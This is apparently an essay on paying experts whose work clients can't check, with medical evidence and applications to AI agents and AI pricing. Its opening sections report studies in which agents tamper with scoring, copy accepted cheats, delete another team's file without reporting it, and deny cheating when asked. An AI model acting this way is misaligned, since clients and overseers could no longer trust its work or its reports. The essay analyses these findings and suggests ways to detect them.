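The test covers 25 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts as cheating any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. A careless human employee might have done the same, so not every case in the table is fraud.

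GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table but a guessing rate of 59 percent, so a client who looked at only one of these numbers would misjudge how far to trust it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. A test for cheating could easily miss this, because work can please a grader without breaking any rule.

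### Whether the cheating responds to incentives

The test that helps with garages also helps with agents. If an agent cheats only because it can't do better, its cheating shouldn't change much when the task stays the same and only the instructions or the acceptance standard change.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and found that explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the original cheating may have been a misunderstanding, in which the agent took a shortcut that nobody had ruled out. Misunderstanding can't explain the remaining 8.5 percent, because those agents had clear instructions.

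Agents are also more likely to cheat when they see others' cheating accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on about 20,000 agents, which were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, although these agents rarely cheated when working alone.

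Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An agent might reasonably infer from an accepted cheat that the client doesn't mind, but a rejection is evidence that the client does. Greed doesn't explain the copying very well either, since a rejected cheat earns nothing. It looks more like imitation, which has no close counterpart in the model of the selfish garage.

Concealment would be stronger evidence of something like fraud. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. It didn't prompt the models to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower limits because its automated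 monitor may miss some cases. A false denial could itself be a mistake, if the model can't accurately report its own actions. Either way, the client can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated.

Models that learn to cheat during training may also go on to more serious kinds of misbehavior. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study, published in August 2026, in which this happened.

Outside the laboratory, users report overeager AI agents far more often than cheating ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and used a language model to classify them. Overeagerness accounted for 43.4 percent of the complaints, and cheating to satisfy a measure of success for 6.0 percent. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can report only what they notice. They can easily spot an agent rewriting a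 file nobody asked it to touch, but they can easily miss a successful cheat because it looks like finished work. The true ratio of overeagerness to cheating is therefore probably lower than seven to one.

Much of what agents get wrong is ordinary error, such as misreading a rule or overlooking a permission, which any reviewer might do. But error alone can't explain why cheating rose and fell in the experiments where the tasks stayed the same. The client doesn't need to decide whether this is dishonesty, which depends on whether a language model can have intentions. It is more useful to know whether the agent's errors are scattered or tend to produce work that passes inspection. Scattered errors turn up about as often in the parts of a job that the client can check as in the rest. If the agent has learned to satisfy the check, the parts the client can check will look better than the others.

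To find out whether an agent is working only to the tests it can see, a client can write two equally difficult sets of tests for the same job and show the agent only one. Suppose a coding agent passes 95 percent of the visible tests. If it also passes about 93 percent of the hidden ones, its failures are probably ordinary mistakes. If it passes only 60 percent, it has either cheated on the visible tests or fitted its code too closely to them. In either case, the client should stop relying on the visible tests. For questions of fact, the client can include some that have no answer and say that "I don't know" is acceptable. An agent that still answers them all confidently will probably also make confident claims it can't support in a tax opinion.

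## Choosing to pay per service, per client or a mixture of both

A client can choose how to pay an expert without knowing whether the expert is honest. Under *fee-for-service*, experts are paid for each service they perform, so they earn more by doing more. Under *capitation*, they receive a fixed payment per client for a set period, however much work they do, which gives them an incentive to do less. A mixture can balance the two incentives, but no payment scheme corrects an expert who misjudges what the client needs. AI providers use versions of both schemes when they charge by the amount of text or by the month.

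### Why more surgeons might mean more operations

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where economists have argued since the 1970s about *supplier-induced demand*. This is extra service that clients buy because the expert who profits from it recommends it. In an ordinary market, extra sellers push prices down, and buyers then decide whether to buy more. Robert Evans argued in 1974 that doctors can also change how much care their patients want, because patients rely on them to say what they need. A doctor with too few patients could keep up his income by recommending more visits to each one.

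In 1978, Victor Fuchs looked for this effect among American surgeons and estimated that 10 percent more surgeons per person led to about 3 percent more operations per person. Fees were no lower where surgeons were plentiful, which is hard to explain if the surgeons were simply competing for patients.

But surgeons may settle where more people are ill, in which case illness would explain both the number of surgeons and the number of operations. Fuchs tried to allow for this by using features of an area that might attract surgeons without affecting how many people were ill. In 1994, David Dranove and Paul Wehner showed that this kind of correction could fail badly. They applied it to childbirth and found that a larger supply of obstetricians appeared to cause more births. Obstetricians don't persuade people to become pregnant, so the method must have picked up something else, such as women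 travelling to places with more doctors.

Even if extra surgeons cause extra operations, some of those operations may be worth having. A new surgeon shortens waiting lists and travel times, so patients who had put up with a bad hip may decide to have it replaced.

### How payment changes the amount of work

Suppose *q* services give a client a benefit of 10*q* − *q*². The first service adds 9, and each further one adds 2 less than the one before. The fifth adds 1 and the sixth reduces the benefit by 1, so five services are best for the client. Suppose also that the expert cares as much about the client's benefit as about their own profit.

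If each service earns the expert a margin of 2, the expert provides six. The sixth leaves the client 1 worse off but earns the expert 2, while a seventh would leave the client 3 worse off. If the client pays a flat fee and each service costs the expert 2 to provide, the expert stops at four, because a fifth would benefit the client by only 1, less than the 2 it costs the expert. If the client pays exactly what each service costs the expert, the expert's profit doesn't depend on the number of services, and the client gets the ideal five.

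This assumes the expert judges the benefit correctly. An expert who believes the benefit is 14*q* − *q*² will provide seven services even when payment only covers the cost. The table adds an expert who makes the opposite mistake.

| What the expert believes the benefit is | Margin of 2 per service | Payment at cost | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*q* − *q*² (correct) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 14*q* − *q*² (too high) | 8 | 7 | 6 |
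| 6*q* − *q*² (too low) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Changing the payment raises or lowers the amount of work all three experts do by the same amount, so the differences between them remain. A client who knew that an expert tended to do too much could offset part of the error with a flat fee. But the same fee would increase the error of an expert who tended to do too little, and clients rarely know which kind of expert they have.

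Five services are best for the client's health, but the fifth costs 2 to provide and brings a benefit of only 1, so whoever pays the bill would do better to stop at four. In this example, an expert paid the flat fee stops at four, because they weigh the client's benefit fully against the cost.

Few experts are likely to be so considerate. An expert who gives the client's benefit only half as much weight as profit will provide three services for the flat fee, although the fourth would be worth more than it costs. A smaller flat fee plus a payment of 1 per service, half its cost, brings the number back to four. Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire made this case for mixed payment in 1986. The less an expert cares about clients, the more of the cost the per-service payment should cover. The scheme fails with a completely selfish expert, who will do no work if each service makes a loss and as much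 as the client will accept if each makes a profit.

### What doctors did when the money changed

To avoid the problem with Fuchs's comparison, later researchers looked for changes in doctors' pay that had nothing to do with patients' health. Gruber and Owings (1996), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, used the 13.5 percent fall in American births between 1970 and 1982. Obstetricians lost work, and a caesarean paid more than a normal delivery. A 10 percent fall in a state's births went with an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean.

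At that rate, the whole fall in births would have added only about 0.8 percentage points to the caesarean rate. The national rate rose by more than ten points in the 1970s alone, so most of the increase must have had other causes. But obstetricians could also have made up lost income in ways the study didn't measure.

Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, paid doctors a smaller extra fee for a caesarean over a vaginal birth than private insurers did. *Physician fees and procedure intensity* (Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, 1999) estimated that this gap in fees could explain between half and three-quarters of the difference in caesarean rates between Medicaid and private patients.

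In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, Grant (2009) repeated an earlier analysis of how fees affect caesarean rates, using the same data, and found a much weaker effect. Fees and caesarean rates had followed similar trends over time, which explained much of the apparent link. The original sample had also accidentally left out several births, and including them weakened the link further. Grant estimated that paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raises the caesarean rate by about one percentage point.

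The clearest evidence on fees comes from Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs, and in 1997 it merged many of its payment regions into larger ones. This raised doctors' fees for the same work in some areas and lowered them in others. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) found that where fees rose by 2 percent, doctors provided 3 percent more care on average. Medicare's spending on that care would therefore have risen by about 5 percent.

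A response that large is less surprising if doctors consider their profit on a service rather than its fee. If a service with a fee of 100 costs the doctor 80 to provide, raising the fee by 2 percent raises the profit by 10 percent.

### How much of the response is inducement

Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more strongly to the Medicare change than treatments that leave doctors less choice. This fits inducement, because doctors can sway patients more easily when neither option is clearly better. But cataract surgery also does a lot of good, and better-paid surgeons may have made time for patients who had been waiting. Clemens and Gottlieb estimated that the extra care had little effect on health. That suggests much of it wasn't needed, although the estimate was imprecise.

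Economists disagree about whether a fee cut should lead doctors to do more or less. A lower fee makes each service less rewarding, so doctors might do less, but it also reduces their income, so they might do more to make up the loss. In 1998, Winnie Yip found that the heart surgeons who lost most from Medicare fee cuts performed more bypass operations. NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* reports the opposite response to Medicaid cuts and suggests a reason for the difference. Some doctors depend on Medicare for much of their income, so they work more to make up for a cut. Medicaid patients are a smaller part of most practices, so a cut takes less of a doctor's income and the lower fee leads them to do less.

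A better test of inducement is to compare patients who know as much as the doctor with patients who don't. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi did this with births in California and Texas, using records that showed which mothers were doctors. Johnson told WRVO (2013), a public radio station, that mothers who were doctors were about 10 percent less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers. The other mothers had more caesareans in hospitals where obstetricians profited from them, while the rate for doctors was about the same in both kinds of hospital.

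The obstetrician's pay mattered only for mothers without medical training. Mothers who are doctors may differ from other mothers in their preferences, or in how likely they seem to sue, but those differences don't easily explain this pattern. Mothers who were doctors and their babies had fewer complications, so these mothers don't seem to have gone without caesareans they needed.

Johnson thought obstetricians were probably unaware that money influenced their decisions. If Johnson is right, inducement is neither clearly fraud nor clearly honest error. An obstetrician can sincerely believe that a caesarean is the safer choice, yet believe it partly because caesareans pay better. A different payment scheme might change this doctor's recommendations, but an appeal to honesty would not.

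### Comparing the schemes in the laboratory

In real practices, doctors often choose how they are paid, and those who prefer to provide many services may choose fee-for-service. To prevent this self-selection, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, assigned the payment scheme at random. They asked 42 medical students in Bonn to act as doctors, 20 under fee-for-service and 22 under capitation. Each student chose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 imaginary patients, and could see how each choice would affect the patient's benefit and their own profit. The researchers donated the monetary value of the patients' benefit to a charity, which spent it on cataract operations.

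The patients needed five services on average, but students gave them 6.6 under fee-for-service and 4.4 under capitation. The harm depended on how much care a patient needed.

| Services the patient needed | Average under fee-for-service | Average under capitation | Benefit lost under fee-for-service | Benefit lost under capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 9% | 15% |
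| 7 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6% | 17% |

Patients who needed little care did better under capitation, and those who needed a lot seemed to do better under fee-for-service, though only the first difference was statistically significant. The losses averaged 10 and 13 percent across all patients, so a client who looked only at the averages would miss most of the effect.

The students gave up much of their profit for their patients. Under fee-for-service they could usually have earned the most by providing all ten services, and under capitation by providing none. Only 8 percent of their choices maximized their own profit. Medical students may be unusually considerate, however. These students could also see exactly what was best for each patient, so the experiment leaves out honest mistakes.

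Jeannette Brosig-Koch and three co-authors later tested mixed payment in a similar experiment with 213 students, published in 2017. Fee-for-service again led to too many services and capitation to too few. Switching the students to a mixture of the two moved their choices significantly closer to what was best for the patient.

Mixed payment has also changed what working doctors do. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe a reform in Quebec that gave doctors a base wage and reduced their fees. The doctors then provided fewer services but spent longer on each. When Denmark added fees to pure capitation (a lump sum per patient), general practitioners did more tests and treatments themselves and referred fewer patients elsewhere. So some of the money capitation saves may be spent on other doctors instead. Capitation also gives doctors a reason to prefer healthy patients, who bring in the same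 payment for less work.

Not every study finds a strong effect. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite a comparison in Ontario in which patients used hospitals equally under both schemes, and a Norwegian study that found only a small difference after allowing for patient and doctor characteristics.

### Paying for AI by the token, the action or the month

Most AI providers charge developers and businesses by the *token*, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. This is fee-for-service, with the token as the unit of service. Models that reason before they answer can use many times more tokens on the reasoning than on the answer. Clients pay for all of the reasoning but usually see only a summary of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation that hidden reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens".

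A provider that charges more for a token than it spends to produce it earns more when an agent reasons for longer, reads more files or repeats a search. A client who receives a long security review can't easily tell whether the agent found anything more by reasoning for longer. If it didn't, the client has paid for overtreatment. This incentive doesn't show that providers make their models wordy on purpose, and a provider whose agents waste tokens may lose customers to a cheaper rival.

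Some platforms that run agents charge for each action instead, such as a call to a database. Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* (2026) objects that clients can't predict how many actions an agent will take. An agent may use one tool on one run and fifteen on the next, and the software that runs it may add steps. If another company's service fails, the client may pay for the agent's retries. The article proposes charging for each task the client starts, and charging more for long tasks.

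A fixed price per task is easier to budget for, but once the task has begun it works like capitation, because the provider gains if the agent stops early. This matters little when the client can see that the job is unfinished, but a security review that stops halfway can look complete.

A flat monthly subscription creates the same temptation on a larger scale. The provider earns most from subscribers who use the service least, and because the fee is fixed, it keeps whatever it saves by answering with a cheaper model or less computation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) points out that a seller who charges by the token gains nothing extra by cutting the reasoning short, since the bill shrinks too.

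These schemes influence an AI agent less directly than a doctor. The agent doesn't receive the money, so changing how clients pay affects its work only if the provider responds by changing the model or its settings. A single client who switches from paying per token to a subscription may get the same work. Over time, though, a provider that earns most of its income from tokens has less reason to train its agents to be brief.

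### Bills that the client can't check

Even if an agent does no unnecessary work, a dishonest provider could bill for tokens that the model never produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible even when the client can read every word, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

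Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half the usual price per token, report twice as many tokens, and take customers from honest rivals while earning just as much per answer.

Clients might protect themselves by asking how likely the model was to produce each token, because unusual ways of splitting the text into tokens would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues tested this on small open models with settings suited to creative writing. With one model, a provider could still have overcharged by up to 11.2 percent without reporting an implausible token. Settings that ruled out more of the unlikely tokens reduced this maximum to 0.28 percent.

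They also prove that a provider who sets a price for each token and adds up those prices can remove the reward for misreporting only by charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it into tokens. If a million tokens cost $10 and a token averages four characters, the equivalent price is $2.50 per million characters. In their tests, a provider who switched to this pricing would have kept the same average profit margin but lost money on a few answers, often those in languages other than English.

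Charging by the character removes one form of overcharging but doesn't prevent overtreatment. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the provider could still make the model wordier. The client also can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

An outside auditor could check the token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a statistical test that detected misreporting after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest provider. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a way for an auditor to check hidden reasoning without reading most of it. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such audits are unreliable as long as the evidence comes from the provider. With agents, an auditor would also need to check the number of calls the agent makes, which *Invisible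 Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns a provider could inflate.

These papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but they don't show that any large provider has done it. A company with a reputation to protect would risk a lot to gain a few percent. The temptation is greater for small, little-known sellers.

### Models that the client can't identify

A seller can also charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. This is overcharging, and it becomes undertreatment if the cheap model can't do the job. Not every substitution is fraud, since a provider may redirect requests to another model when its servers are busy.

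*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs of model substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models on each of three popular services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, some requests for GPT-5 produced answers that looked like those of a small open model.

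When the researchers tried the method on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged only 3 percent of honest cases. At that rate, 24 cases would produce about one false alarm, not 11. The results don't carry over to official providers, and the models are now well out of date.

A model can pass an identity test and still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers bought it from Google, but about 37 percent through the resellers, even though the identity test matched the right model at all three. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, so a client who relies on a reseller should test the quality of the answers as well as the model's identity.

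Clients can't spot subtler substitutions by reading the text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version that is cheaper to run, but it did no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because models can usually give their family name but not their size or whether they have been compressed.

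Newer tests are better at detecting answers that come from a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests, at a cost of less than 16 cents, and measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. When a seller replaced 10 percent of answers, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the replacement in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It wrongly flagged honest sellers at most 7 percent of the time. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, so the test works only if the developer has published it.

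For other models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask a seller for random numbers and compare the patterns with those from a trusted source. Their test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of differences in compression and software. A flag is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud. If the client suspects the developer itself, there may be no trusted source, and the client has to rerun planted tasks instead.

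### Matching the payment to the job

The Bonn experiment suggests paying a flat price for small, routine jobs and paying by usage for large or unpredictable ones. For an AI agent, a flat price suits tasks where the client can see whether the work is finished, such as writing a program that has a good test suite. For a security review or a literature search, the bigger danger is that the agent stops too soon, so paying by the token is safer if the client can limit waste.

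A mixed scheme would combine a fixed fee per task with a price per token close to the provider's cost. Clients don't know that cost, but they can estimate it for open models, because many companies sell access to the same model and competition should push their prices towards cost. *API-TAIL* tested 17 such services for a single model. However, a suspiciously low price may mean that the seller inflates the token count or runs a cheaper model.

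Clients who pay by usage should set a spending limit. They should probably not tell the seller what it is, since German computer shops charged more when customers named a high limit.

Unlike a patient, a client using an AI agent can also measure how much the extra work helps. Suppose a client plants 20 security holes in a copy of old code and runs the same agent at three levels of effort. The agent finds 12 holes for $5 at the lowest level, 16 for $10 at the middle level, and 16 for $30 at the highest. On this evidence, the last $20 bought nothing, whether the provider was padding the bill or believed that more reasoning would help. The client should repeat the runs before relying on a small difference, and should plant several kinds of holes, because the highest level may be worth its price for those that are hardest to find.

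## Writing guarantees and paying for results

A flat fee or a price per token pays the expert whether or not the work succeeds. A guarantee makes part of the payment depend on the result. If a garage promises to compensate owners whose leaks return, it takes on part of the owner's loss from a bad repair. Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that buyers can also use guarantees to tell which sellers are good, because a bad seller has to pay out more often.

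Suppose good garages fail on 5 repairs in 100 and bad ones on 40, and a garage can charge 10 more per repair if it promises to pay the customer 50 for each failure. The promise costs a good garage 2.50 per repair on average and a bad one 20. Only the good garage gains by making it, so the customer can treat the promise as a sign of quality.

This works only if owners notice failures and can prove them. If they collect on only one failure in ten, the promise costs the good garage 0.25 per repair and the bad one 2. Both can then afford to make it to get the extra 10, so owners can no longer use it to distinguish the good garage from the bad one.

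A guarantee never pays out for overtreatment, because the car works. If a garage fits a new cooler in every car, it has no failures, so even the most generous guarantee costs it nothing. The same applies to honest mistakes. An owner can claim if the mechanic mistook a major fault for a minor one, but not if the mechanic mistook a minor fault for a major one.

### When only the client knows whether the repair worked

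Some failures, such as lasting pain, are obvious to the client but impossible to prove. A guarantee then lets the client cheat by reporting that a successful treatment failed. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm (2018) looked for a contract that would work even when the client could lie about the result.

In their model, the client can verify which service the expert performed, but the contract still has to deal with three temptations:

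- The expert can skip the diagnosis, since nobody can observe the effort it takes.
- The expert can lie about what the diagnosis showed.
- The client can lie about whether the cheap service worked.

Equal mark-up prices remove the expert's incentive to lie, but they also discourage careful diagnosis. A garage that earns the same profit whichever part it fits loses money if it pays for a diagnosis. Bester and Dahm prove that under such prices, the expert makes a diagnosis only if it costs the expert nothing. A money-back guarantee would make the garage more careful, but a car owner whose new gasket worked could claim that it failed and collect the refund.

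One solution is for the expert to promise the expensive service, at no extra charge, to any client who reports that the cheap one failed. A car owner who reports that a new gasket didn't work gets a new cooler and still pays only for the gasket. An owner whose car runs has no use for a cooler, and so no reason to lie. The garage has to pay for the cooler, so it has a reason to diagnose carefully.

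With the costs used earlier, a gasket costs the garage 20, a cooler costs it 60, and four cars in ten need a cooler. Suppose the garage is to earn 20 per car if it doesn't bother with a diagnosis. The contract then sets these prices:

| What happens | Owner pays | Garage spends | Garage keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler straight away | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Gasket that works | 64 | 20 | 44 |
| Gasket that fails, then a free cooler | 64 | 80 | −16 |

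A garage that fits a gasket in every car earns 44 on six cars in ten and loses 16 on the other four, an average of 20 per car. Fitting a cooler in every car also averages 20. If the garage diagnoses each car with 90 percent accuracy and follows the diagnosis, its average before the cost of diagnosis rises to about 31.5, so it will diagnose as long as this costs less than about 11.5 per car.

Unlike an ordinary guarantee, these prices also discourage deliberate overtreatment, because the garage earns most from a gasket that works. They do less about overtreatment by honest mistake. Out of 100 cars, the garage will wrongly fit gaskets in 4, and their owners will get a free cooler. It will also fit coolers in 6 cars that needed only a gasket, and their owners will get nothing back.

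### Why delay spoils the contract

So far the owner has lost nothing by waiting for the second repair. If waiting harms the owner, the garage should earn less after a failure, so that it takes that harm into account. But any money it gives up would go to the owner, who could then profit by reporting a false failure. It therefore becomes harder to keep both sides honest as the delay matters more.

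Suppose a working car is worth 150, and both sides count anything that happens at a second visit at half its value. The 90 percent diagnosis is then worth making if it costs up to 19 per car, but no contract of this kind can get the garage to spend more than about 5.8 on it. If the diagnosis costs 10, the best remaining option is to skip the diagnosis and order a cooler for every car, although six in ten don't need one. If a second repair would come too late to help at all, the contract gives the garage no reason to spend anything on diagnosis.

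Bester and Dahm identify two solutions. If a court could confirm the failure, the garage could compensate the client for the delay. The client could also hire one expert to diagnose and another to do the repair. If the client reported a failure, the diagnosing expert would receive less and the repairing expert more. The client's total bill would stay the same, so the client would gain nothing by lying.

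The contract also assumes that the free service is worthless to a client who doesn't need it, but the owner of an old cooler might welcome a new one anyway. The contract seems more practical for surgery, since few people would have a needless operation just because it was free. Bester and Dahm cite a proposal to sell heart bypass surgery at a single price that includes any return to hospital within 90 days.

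### What happened when Britain paid doctors for results

In 2004, Britain began paying general practitioners for meeting 146 targets, and these payments could provide up to about a quarter of a practice's income. Some targets were for results, such as getting patients' blood pressure below a set level, and others were for steps, such as measuring it.

The doctors scored well. Tim Doran and colleagues reported in 2006 that the median English practice had met the clinical targets for 83.4 percent of eligible patients in the first year. But practices could exclude patients they considered unsuitable for a target. The median practice excluded 6 percent of patients, and 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent. Practices that excluded more patients tended to score higher. Many exclusions were surely reasonable, since pursuing a strict target can harm a frail patient, but the doctors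 whose pay depended on the score also influenced who counted towards it.

In 2009, Stephen Campbell and colleagues published a study that had tracked 42 practices since before the scheme began. Care for asthma and diabetes improved faster at first under the scheme, but the improvement had slowed by 2007. The parts of asthma and heart care that earned no payment had become worse. Patients also saw their usual doctor less often.

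Andrew Ryan and colleagues later compared Britain with other rich countries and found no significant reduction in deaths from the diseases the scheme targeted, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a health service that looked only at the scores would have thought the scheme more successful than it was.

### What counts as a result for an AI agent

Under *outcome-based pricing*, the customer owes payment only when a defined result is counted as achieved. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products used this pricing, up from 18 percent six months earlier.

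It looks like a strong guarantee, because the client pays nothing for failure. Its value depends on who decides what failure is. Three offers from 2026 show how much this can vary:

| | Intercom's Fin | OpenAI's trial | Cognition's Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Customer service | Customer service and other tasks | Software engineering |
| Who defines success | Mostly Intercom | Not public | Cognition |
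| Who measures it | Intercom | Not public | An AI agent built by Cognition |
| What the client gets if the work fails | No charge | No charge | Credits for more use of Devin |

Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers questions from a business's customers. The business is the client, but its customers see whether an answer helped. Under Fin's billing terms, Intercom charges the business $0.99 for each resolved conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or stays silent for 24 hours after receiving it. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

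A customer who gives up in frustration therefore usually counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) compares the seller to a referee who is paid for certifying the result. In Bester and Dahm's model, the contract had to stop clients from inventing failures. Fin's terms have the opposite weakness, because customers who get a wrong answer have little reason to report it, and many won't know it was wrong.

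The price list also includes sales leads. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a price of $9.99 when Fin classifies a potential buyer as meeting the business's criteria and $0.99 when it doesn't. The business writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, and Intercom earns about ten times as much from a yes, which creates the same temptation as a higher mark-up on coolers. But a sales team will probably notice a run of poor leads, and the business can look up each conversation it paid for.

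Definitions can also change. Under an earlier version of the terms, described by Sher in *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, businesses paid $0.99 per resolution. Under the current terms, they also pay $0.99 for some conversations that Fin hands to a person, if the business set up the procedure to end that way. That may be fair, since Fin has done what the business asked, but a client who compares bills over time should know that the unit has changed.

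According to *OpenAI cambia las reglas* (Luis A., 2026), Zendesk, a competitor, has a language model check within 72 hours whether each problem was really solved, rather than relying on silence alone. This should identify some frustrated customers, but it may miss a fluent answer that misstates the business's rules, especially if the checking model doesn't have the rules either.

OpenAI's offer is harder to judge. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that some major customers could pay only when the AI completed tasks such as customer support conversations. 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026) attributes this to one person with direct knowledge and says OpenAI declined to comment. In September, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly that it was experimenting with pricing based on business outcomes (Hu,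 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*). The reports don't explain how OpenAI decides that a task is complete, or whether the result must also be correct.

Paying for business results, such as higher sales, avoids some of the problems of counting conversations, but makes it harder to tell how much the agent contributed. 机器之心 gives the example of a company whose sales rise by 20 percent in the three months after it adopts an AI agent. The agent may have helped, but so may a new product, an advertising campaign or the season. A seller paid a share of the increase has an incentive to credit all of it to the agent.

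### A guarantee that counts hours

Cognition promises large customers of its coding agent, Devin, that if Devin delivers less engineering value than they pay for, the company will make up the difference, up to $10 million (Wu 2026, *AI should earn its keep*). The compensation comes as free usage credits (Cognition, *The AI Productivity Guarantee*).

Cognition measures the value with another AI agent, which reviews each completed session, decides whether the output was useful, and estimates how long a human engineer would have taken to produce it. Cognition converts those hours into dollars at a standard global rate. Near the end of the annual contract, it compares the total with the customer's usage.

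Cognition published its evidence for the estimator, which many sellers wouldn't have done. *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) compares the estimator's figures with estimates by 126 users for 258 sessions. On the 233 sessions that Cognition hadn't used to develop the estimator, about half of its figures were within a factor of two of the user's. The users' total was 1.4 times the estimator's, so the estimator seems to have undercounted the hours overall.

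Errors in both directions largely cancel out over thousands of sessions. But if users overestimate how long the work would have taken them, the estimator will too, because Cognition calibrated it to their answers, some of which it collected in interviews.

The hours are also a poor measure of whether the work was right. A session that produces code changes counts as useful once the client's engineers accept any of them. Cognition acknowledges that this misses defects found later. Sessions that produce no code, such as a scan for security holes, count unless a separate classifier labels them unproductive, so a scan that misses a serious hole could easily count as useful.

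Suppose a client spends $1 million on Devin in a year and the estimator credits Devin with 12,000 useful hours. At $100 an hour, that is $1.2 million of value, so Cognition owes nothing. If the client later had to throw away the code from a third of those hours, the true value was at most $800,000, but Cognition still owes nothing. The same is true if that code worked perfectly but nobody needed it. The estimator does leave out some waste, such as repeated attempts and summary reports that a human engineer wouldn't have written. But a needless feature that engineers accept adds hours to Devin's total, so overtreatment can make the guarantee less likely to pay out.

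A global rate also leaves some losses uncovered. A client whose engineers cost $50 an hour would value 12,000 hours at $600,000, which is $400,000 less than it spent, but it would receive no credits.

The guarantee gives some information about quality, because Cognition would be foolish to offer it if Devin often produced nothing usable. But Cognition had reviewed its past productivity data before making the offer, so it had a good idea of how often it would have to pay based on its own estimator.

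### How a business can pay for 60 wrong answers

In a hypothetical month, a customer service agent priced per resolution on Fin's terms handles 700 conversations that count as resolved. Its answers are wrong in 80 of them. Twenty of those customers notice and return to the same conversation, so the seller cancels those charges. The other 60 never come back, so the buyer still pays for their conversations.

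The business pays $673.20 for 680 conversations, including $59.40 for the 60 wrong answers. Judging by the cancelled charges, fewer than 3 percent of the answers were wrong, but the true figure was more than 11 percent. The charges for the 20 customers who noticed are cancelled only if they return to the same conversation. If they phone the business instead, it may pay for their wrong answers too.

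The seller's incentive to let the agent guess matters more than the wasted $59.40. Suppose the agent has a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If it hands the customer to a person, the seller earns nothing. If it guesses, the seller gets paid when the answer is right or when the customer doesn't notice it is wrong. Three-quarters of wrong answers go unnoticed in this example, so the seller gets paid for 80 percent of such guesses.

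The fee encourages guessing even more than the test described earlier does, because most wrong answers earn it too. Refunding every wrong answer would help, but guessing would still earn the seller more than handing the conversation over, because the seller would keep the fee for the one guess in five that was right. If the business wants the agent to answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure, each wrong answer would have to cost the seller nine times the fee, or $8.91.

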